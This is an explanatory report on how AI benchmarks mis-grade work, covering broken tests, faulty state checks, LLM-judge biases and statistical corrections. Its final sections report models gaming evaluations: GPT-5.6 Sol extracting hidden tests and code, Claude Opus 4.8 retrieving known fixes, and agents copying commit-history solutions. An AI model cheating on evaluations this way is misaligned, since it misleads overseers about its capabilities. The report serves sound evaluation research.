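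A model can still pass a broken task by guessing an obvious function name or following the conventions of the surrounding code. It may also know the original fix from its training, and The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit history. Both passes and failures on broken tasks are therefore weak evidence of a model's capability. To correct the scores, an evaluator would have to remove the broken tasks and recalculate each model's score from the rest. Dividing a score by the share of sound tasks would not work, since 80.3% divided by 70% is about 115%.

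OpenAI was also auditing a test used to rank its own models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index. Codex's score on the index rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

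OpenAI therefore had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark. But doing so meant retracting its own advice, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for a different reason, the copied solutions. Outsiders can also check particular faults, such as the OpenLibrary one, against the public tasks. The overall 30% deserves more caution because it depends on many judgements about what a prompt implies, and OpenAI's two reviews differed by 49 tasks.

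### Errors in checks on the final state

State checks have similar problems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find them. The checklist covers *outcome validity*, which is whether a positive verdict means that the agent completed the task, and *task validity*, which is whether an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found faults in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven.

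Their clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

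The check was accurate about the state of the database, but it could not distinguish an agent that had applied the rules correctly from one that had done no work. Running a do-nothing agent before release would have exposed the problem with very little effort.

Zhu and colleagues also measured errors in other graders:

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
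| KernelBench | Whether code for graphics processors matches a trusted version on random inputs | The inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Whether a "SLEEP" command from a database attack appears in the log | The command can appear in the log without running | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | Whether a reply contains the expected text, or satisfies a language model | Replies with irrelevant extra text, and some empty replies, pass | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
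| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Particular elements of web pages | The websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

KernelBench uses *fuzz testing*, in which the grader automatically generates many inputs. But even thousands of inputs may all test the same behavior. For example, a common function in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

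Most of the errors in the table raised scores, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found many that lowered them. It examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. Two language models labelled each run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

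| Benchmark | Failures audited | Successes graded as failures | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected them. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

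The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, including all the difficult ones, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one human group.

The effect on a benchmark score depends on how many failures there are. If an agent's measured score is s, a share f of its failures were really successes, and all its passes were genuine, then

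corrected score = s + (1 − s) × f

The audit found that 10.7% of failures were really successes. At that rate, a score of 40% should be about 46%, and 80% should be about 82%. These corrections assume that the passes were genuine, but Dong and colleagues did not audit any passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's grader was too lenient, and Dong and colleagues found that it rejected correct work. Both can be true because a text match can accept a padded reply on one task and reject a correct answer with unexpected wording on another.

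### Why a consistent grader can still be wrong

Most of these graders are deterministic, so they can give the same wrong result every time, as with the Terminal-Bench tests that checked only one location for a script. Similarly, every evaluator who ran the pylint tests on a correct patch that did not define `get_annotation` would get an import error.

Comparing graders cannot reveal this kind of error when there is only one. *Measurement Without Validity* finds that three of the four benchmarks it examines use a single deterministic scoring rule. The paper treats the reliability of that scoring as undefined because there is no second rater to compare it with.

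Running the model more times doesn't correct for faulty tests. It averages out random variation in the model's behaviour, but a test that rejects a correct approach will reject it every time, so the estimate becomes more precise but is still wrong.

Some test-based graders are inconsistent. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of the patch. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified items that it has validated on its own infrastructure. These faults are easier to catch than consistent ones because the same patch passes on one machine and fails on another.

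### Grading deliberately broken solutions

One way to test a grader is to give it work that is known to be wrong. In *mutation testing*, programmers introduce one small fault into a correct program to make a "mutant", then check whether the tests reject it. In the shop example, a mutant that printed "$5.0" for 500 cents would have passed, exposing the gap in the test.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a benchmark of 110 programming tasks from video game projects. With help from language models, the researchers made 567 mutants of the reference solutions for 72 of the tasks, and they reviewed the mutants to confirm that each was faulty. The tests rejected 550 of them, or 97.0%. La and colleagues call this an upper bound on the detection rate for new bugs, because they had also used the mutants to find and repair weak tests.

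The mutants also showed which kinds of test were needed to catch certain faults. In an online game, a player's health may change correctly on the server but never update on another player's screen. A test that runs one function by itself will not detect this. The full set of tests caught 65 of the 67 mutants with faults in how the server and players' machines share information. Of those 65, 55 were caught only by tests that ran a complete game session.

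A mutant is a correct solution with one thing wrong, and an agent's failed attempt may be very different, so La and colleagues also examined 1,210 submissions from real agents. 493 submissions passed every test other than the full-session ones, but 209 of those failed at least one full-session test. Without the full-session tests, each agent's score would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher.

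Mutation testing finds graders that are too lenient. To find graders that are too strict, benchmark builders need correct solutions that differ from the reference. Checking that the reference solution passes is not enough. The human fix for pylint passes its own tests, but a second programmer who solved the task without seeing those tests would probably have chosen another function name and failed, which would have shown that the tests were too strict.

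### Auditing passes as well as failures

People tend to investigate failures, because a surprising failure looks like a bug and a pass looks like success. But an audit of failures alone can only raise a score. Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 items. An evaluator audits 50 of its 200 failures, finds that 5 were correct, and estimates that 20 of the 200 were. The corrected score rises from 60% to 64%. If the evaluator also audits 50 passes and finds 5 wrong, about 30 of the 300 passes should go. The score is then

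(300 + 20 − 30) / 500 = 58%

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct patches. Zhu and colleagues report the opposite error, citing work by Yu and colleagues in which agents passed 5.2% of the items without producing a correct patch. They add that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed that they would have rejected every patch that had failed.

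In La and colleagues' check of GameEngineBench, two experts reviewed 195 submissions, from the same five agents on each of 39 randomly drawn tasks, and upheld the benchmark's verdict on every one. Both experts reviewed 30 of the submissions and initially disagreed on 3 because the task descriptions were ambiguous. They settled those by discussion.

If n independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 195 submissions, that limit is about 1.5%. But a faulty test could affect all five submissions on the same task, so it is safer to use the 39 tasks as n, which gives a limit of about 8%.

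## Grading by language models and human experts

Software can check whether a test passes or a database has changed, but not whether a legal memo is persuasive or a slide deck is clear. For work like this, evaluators ask human experts to grade the output, or give a large language model (LLM) written instructions and have it grade. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*.

### Reference answers, rubrics and pairwise choices

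In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. This goes further than using a language model to extract an answer, because the judge also grades it. For example, the judge can accept "the city of Paris, in northern France" when the reference answer is "Paris".

Longer work may need a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry a number of points. Suppose a model has to prepare a profit and loss statement for a concert tour. An invented rubric, applied to one response, might look like this:

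| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for each concert matches the source files | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Foreign tax is deducted at each country's rate | 3 | No | 0 |
| Costs are grouped by category | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Every figure is in US dollars | 1 | Yes | 1 |

score = points earned / points available = 7 / 10 = 70%

The score depends on the judge's four yes-or-no decisions and on the weights the rubric's author chose. If the author had given the tax criterion 8 points, the same four decisions would have produced 7/15, or 47%. An accountant might consider the statement unusable under either weighting, since the profit is wrong.

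In a *pairwise choice*, a grader decides which of two responses is better, so no weights are needed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request, its accompanying files and unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the pieces. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, each model made three attempts at each task and three experts graded each attempt. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional.

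A win rate depends on the opponent, so a loss does not mean the work was bad. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

### Biases in LLM judges

In a pairwise choice, a judge may favour whichever response comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 10% of comparisons regardless of content, and judges the other 90% correctly. If a model deserves to win half the time and its response always comes first, it wins 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55% of comparisons. Randomising the order brings this back to 50%. But a model that deserves to win 70% of the time still wins only 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 68%, because order still decides 10% of the comparisons. Evaluators can measure this bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the judge changes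 its choice.

A preference for long answers is harder to separate from good judgement, because longer answers often contain more of what the rubric asks for. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers from known pieces, each with a checklist of ten elements it might contain. Answers with more sentences tended to contain more of the elements (a correlation of 0.63). To weaken the link between length and content, Zhu replaced about 65% of the missing elements with distractors, which were sentences of similar length on the same topic that made a different claim.

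The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was lenient. It credited 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. These figures cover 180 answers, since Zhu's software could not read the judge's verdicts on the other 30. Overall, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the elements, but with a pass mark of six out of ten, it got 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions wrong. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might have prevented many of them.

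A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses, though lower agreement alone does not show that the grader favoured those models.

Judges do not always favor models from their own family. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model in the same family, and from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge scored Gemma 3 at 66.7% when its true accuracy was 76.6%, and Qwen at 78.2% when its true accuracy was 71.8%. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, also underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen. The answers themselves probably influenced these errors more than the judge's family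 did.

Some evaluators assess a judge with reliability statistics from educational testing instead of comparing its verdicts with correct ones. One of these statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers. Zhu calculated it as 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct ones, so a flawless judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. The 0.522 therefore mostly reflects the variation among the answers rather than the judge's accuracy.

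### How judge errors change a score

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of a judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect. *Sensitivity*, q1, is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and *specificity*, q0, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7.

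Suppose that a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge accepts 360 of the 400 correct answers. It also accepts 30% of the 600 incorrect ones, which is another 180. The raw score is therefore 54%, although the true accuracy is 40%. For a true accuracy t,

expected raw score = t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in t gives

expected raw score = (1 − q0) + t(q0 + q1 − 1)

With this judge, the raw score is 30% for a model that gets everything wrong and rises by only 0.6 points for each point of true accuracy:

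| True accuracy | Expected raw score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

When true accuracy is low, measured accuracy is too high because most of the answers are wrong, which gives the judge many chances to accept a wrong answer and few to reject a correct one. When true accuracy is high, measured accuracy is too low for the opposite reason. The errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, where out of 1,000 answers the judge rejects 75 of the 750 correct ones and accepts 75 of the 250 incorrect ones.

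The distortion can be large. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 a raw score of 72.3% on law questions, but Gemma 3's true accuracy was 33.4%.

Solving the equation for t gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated true accuracy = (raw score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If two models have raw scores of 50% and 56% from the example judge, their estimated true accuracies are

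(0.50 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 33%

(0.56 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 43%

After correction, both models score lower, and the gap between them is 10 points instead of 6. The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. When J is close to 0, dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the other figures.

### What the correction costs

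Nobody knows q1 and q0 in advance. Evaluators estimate them from *calibration labels*, which are human verdicts on a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. If the judge has graded so many other answers that their sampling error is negligible, the formula in Lee and colleagues for the variance of the corrected score becomes

variance ≈ [(1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

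where m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration sample.

With 100 labels of each type, the model with a raw score of 50% has a corrected score of 33%, with a 95% margin of about 10.5 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 880 labels split equally, or about 700 with the best possible split. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample, perhaps ten labels of each type, to work out which type to collect more of.

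These labels can be expensive. A GDPval expert took 109 minutes on average to review a task for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. At that price, 880 labels would cost about $76,000.

An evaluator could instead have the experts grade the model directly. For a model with a true accuracy of 33%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points would then take only about 340 labels. Using the judge in this example requires more expert labels, because the evaluator needs so many to measure the judge's errors.

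A better judge can reverse this. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than human grading with the same number of labels. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

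With a weaker judge, the correction saves money only if the evaluator uses one set of labels for many models. Reusing the labels is reasonable if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from model to model.

### When the judge is not equally accurate on both models

If the judge is equally accurate on two models, comparing them is fairly safe. The 1 − q0 term appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

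true gap = raw gap / J

The raw gap is too small, but it favours the right model as long as J is positive.

If a judge is slightly less accurate on a new version's answers than on the old version's, a real gain can appear as a loss. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. A new version of a product raises true accuracy from 63% to 65%, and the measured gain should be 1.7 points. Suppose, however, that the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The judge then rejects a further 3% of the 65% that are correct, which takes away 1.95 points. The true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and testing on more tasks would not correct the error.

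Fiedler found a much larger reversal on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. The answer key gave the true accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and two judges graded their reasoning. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's accuracy from Qwen's answers alone and applied it to both models, as an evaluator might when a new model arrives and there is no money for more labels. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points was as follows, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

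| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ (described below) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers in the calibration sample but only 74.6% of Gemma's. As a result, the raw scores favoured Qwen, although Gemma was actually ahead by almost 5 points. The shared correction divided the raw gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made it more than two and a half times as large. This put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with an interval far from zero.

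Using each model's own labels removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

Fiedler's judges had an unusually hard task, and most judges that work from a reference answer will probably do better than they did. They saw no answer key, and Fiedler removed each model's final answer before they read its reasoning. They also had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key recorded only whether the final letter was right. If Gemma often reached the right letter through insufficient reasoning, some of the judge's "errors" were fair criticism. But the shared correction would mislead in the same way whatever caused the difference.

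Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. This would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero even though the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were almost tied. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving that made shared labels attractive.

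### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the judge's scores in a different way. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a labelled sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts the full score by that amount:

estimate = judge's score on all answers + (human score − judge's score on the labelled sample)

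Suppose the judge gives a model 70% on 5,000 answers. On a random 200 of that model's answers, human graders give 55% and the judge gives 65%. The judge's score was 10 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 10 points from 70% to get an estimate of 60%.

The variant in Fiedler's table, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

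In the example this is 55% + λ × 5 points. With λ = 1 the result is again 60%, and with λ = 0 it is the human score alone. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which gives approximately

λ = t(1 − t)·J / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the judge's raw score. As J falls towards 0, so does λ, and a useless judge drops out of the calculation. The Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, divides by J and becomes more unstable as the judge gets worse.

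For the earlier judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, and a model with a true accuracy of 33%, λ is about 0.53. Getting a 5-point margin takes about 230 labels, compared with 340 for human grading alone and at least 700 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using the judge this way saves money, but the evaluator needs new labels for every model.

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the labelled sample differs from the answers under test. Suppose the example judge gives a raw score of 60% to a model whose true accuracy is 50%. If the evaluator took the labels from an easier set, on which the model's accuracy was 75%, the judge's errors would cancel out and its score on that set would also be 75%. Basic prediction-powered inference would therefore make no adjustment and report 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct figure of 50%, because it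 needs only q1 and q0 from the labelled sample, and these can stay the same when the questions get easier.

The choice between the methods therefore depends on which assumption is safer. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for a different mix of correct and incorrect answers but not for a judge whose error rates differ between models, and prediction-powered inference does the reverse. An evaluator who can draw a random sample from each model's test answers has good reason to prefer prediction-powered inference, since random sampling ensures that its assumption holds.

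It was also the only method in the table that showed Gemma ahead in biology, but it put the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true figure of 4.8. Fiedler advises seriously doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

### Agreement between human experts

All of these corrections treat the human verdict as correct, so errors by human graders carry over into the result. Researchers usually check for such errors by having two people grade the same work and seeing how often they agree.

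In GDPval, a grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues define the agreement between two grades H₁ and H₂ as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Averaged over all the graded work, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

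Figures like these are easy to overrate, because graders who decided at random would often agree too. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. Suppose that two experts grade the same 100 answers:

| | Expert B: correct | Expert B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: correct | 70 | 10 |
| Expert A: incorrect | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each of them marks 80% of answers correct, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the experts achieved:

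kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

If each expert had marked half of the answers correct and they had still agreed on 80% of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.60.

The same effect matters in GDPval, where GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If ties are ignored, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, though Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. They did not report kappa because their grades are ordered, with a tie halfway between a win and a loss. But weighted kappa can handle ordered grades and would have made the 70.8% easier to interpret.

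Human graders can also favour a model if they recognise it, so evaluators try to hide the source of each piece of work. OpenAI removed model names from GDPval's filenames but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so some experts may have guessed which model they were grading. Rewriting everything in one style would have hidden the source better, but it would also have removed part of what the experts were grading, which included style and layout as well as accuracy.

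Expert grading is slow, so later users of GDPval have looked for substitutes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) removed the names of the AI systems from GDPval work and used an LLM judge to compare it. In a check of three small judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each pair agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts. The experts' figure was lower, at 70.8%, but the two measures differ, and LLM judges can agree with one another because they make the same mistakes.

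Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of GDPval, GDPval-AA v2, and reports Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise results, so its figures are not comparable with the original win rates. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval. It calls its automated grader experimental and does not use it for 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because the grader has no internet access and can run only Python code.

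### What "correct" means when experts disagree

GDPval's experts disagree about less settled matters than whether a proof is correct, where a closer look usually shows that one of the mathematicians made a mistake. When other experts regraded the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work to the human's in 23% of their ratings.

If each comparison does have a right answer and experts sometimes miss it, their agreement gives a rough idea of how often. Leave ties aside, and suppose that each expert is right with probability r and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

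r² + (1 − r)² = 0.708, so r ≈ 0.82

Even a perfect judge would then agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. A judge that is right with probability j agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong, so for GDPval's automated grader

0.82j + 0.18(1 − j) = 0.657, so j ≈ 0.74

The grader's agreement with experts was 5 percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other, but on these assumptions its accuracy is 8 points below theirs. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, which makes it a better standard for calibrating a grader than one expert's opinion. These figures are rough, because agreement varied from model to model and experts with similar training may make the same mistakes.

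But there may be no right answer. If six out of ten lawyers prefer the first of two memos and four prefer the second, all ten may have good reasons. A majority vote would hide this split by recording a clear win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the target may have to be the distribution of human judgements instead of a single correct label. An evaluator would then report that 60% of lawyers preferred the first memo, and would test a judge on how well it predicts that percentage.

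## Runs with cheating, refusals or technical failures

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still produce a verdict that is hard to interpret. Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug in three runs. In the first, it copies the published fix from the web, and its patch passes every test. In the second, the server runs out of memory halfway through. In the third, a safety filter blocks the run before the model can answer. The grader gives these runs 1, 0 and 0, but none of the verdicts is good evidence of whether the model can fix the bug.

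When a run involves cheating, a refusal or a technical failure, an evaluator can count it as a success, count it as a failure, discard it or run the task again. Choosing the rule before seeing the scores is safest, because an evaluator who has seen them can pick the most convenient rule.

### One set of runs, four scores

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It solves 52 fairly, passes 8 by cheating and fails 30, and the other 10 runs crash.

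| Cheating runs | Crashed runs | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 60/100 = 60% | How often does the agent get a passing grade by any means? |
| Failure | Failure | 52/100 = 52% | How often does it complete the task within the rules, on this equipment? |
| Discarded | Failure | 52/92 = 57% | When it keeps to the rules, how often does it succeed on this equipment? |
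| Discarded | Discarded | 52/82 = 63% | When it keeps to the rules and the equipment works, how often does it succeed? |

A buyer who plans to use the same equipment should probably look at the 52%. A researcher interested in the model's ability might prefer the 63%, but treating it as a success rate for all 100 tasks assumes that the 18 discarded runs would have succeeded as often as the rest, adding about 11 fair successes. That estimate is too high if the agent mostly cheats and crashes on hard tasks.

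Without that assumption, the evaluator knows only that the agent would have solved between 52 and 70 of the tasks if nothing had gone wrong. Rerunning the crashed tasks narrows the range. If 5 of the 10 succeed on the second attempt, the score with cheating counted as failure is 57%. But the evaluator must choose which runs to repeat by the cause of the problem, not by the grade, because repeating the 30 ordinary failures as well would measure success within two attempts instead of one.

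### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to make this choice for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving the evaluation result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

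METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which it reads off a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs:

| Cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
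| Success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A strong model solves most short tasks, so the long ones largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. With so few long tasks left, very different curves fit the data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

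METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which cheating attempts METR detected and how it scored them. The two larger estimates are also outside the range its tasks can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and even the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate extends well past that limit. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different numbers from the same model.

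METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities.

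This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because a trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it, and OpenAI's benchmark scores may also include undetected cheating. But METR only needed to rule out a very large jump in ability, which takes less precision than choosing between 11 and 71 hours.

### Whether cheating should count as failure

The case for METR's standard rule is that a task includes its constraints, so an agent that breaks them has not completed the task. A successful exploit is also poor evidence that the model can do the intended work, and counting it as a success would reward developers whose models are good at finding loopholes.

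A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, since an agent that finds the answer may stop there whether or not it could have worked it out. Counting cheating as failure therefore mixes capability with propensity to cheat, so of two equally able models, the one that cheats more will score lower.

In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* described an audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history, instead of deriving one. Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and internet access restricted to package downloads, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

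If Cursor had simply counted the retrieved fixes as failures, the score would have been

0.37 × 87.1% ≈ 32%

This is 41 points below the model's score when it could not look up the answer. In the original runs, the model retrieved the fix on about 401 tasks, solved about 236 without doing so and failed 94. It passed about 534 in the restricted runs. Even if those passes included all 330 other tasks, the remaining 204 must be among the 401 where it had retrieved the fix. The model could therefore solve at least half of those 401 tasks without looking up the answer.

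The 73.0% may still include fixes that the model remembers from its training, so it isn't a pure measure of coding ability either. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web. On the tasks that OpenAI judged broken because their tests demand unstated details, copying the original fix may be the easiest way to pass, so some of the 14-point drop may reflect bad tests.

Restricting access can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 in the standard harness, 79.2% to 77.8%, but lost to it in the restricted one, 71.6% to 74.4%. Cursor has a commercial interest in the audit because it prefers benchmarks built from private code, including its own. But the audit also reflects poorly on Cursor's own model, which had the largest drop of the models Cursor reports for SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points.

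Rerunning in a restricted environment measures capability more directly than rescoring the original runs, but it requires a second evaluation and knowledge of which loopholes to close. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests an approach that takes less work. Evaluators may be able to discard cheating runs when they are rare, and might automatically score them as failures when they are common. This is sensible because discarding a few runs barely changes a score, while discarding many can leave an evaluator in METR's position.

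The evaluator has to tell the model what counts as cheating. CAISI found that its prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, was too strict. The prompt forbade looking up additional information about the vulnerability, so a reviewer could have marked a model as cheating for downloading the target software's source code, which human researchers often do. CAISI had not meant to forbid this and rewrote the rule to allow it.

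### Finding cheating in transcripts

A run that passes a test suite by cheating gets the same score as an honest pass, so evaluators look for cheating in the transcripts. METR does about 1,000 runs for a time horizon estimate, six on each task. It flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual reading. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

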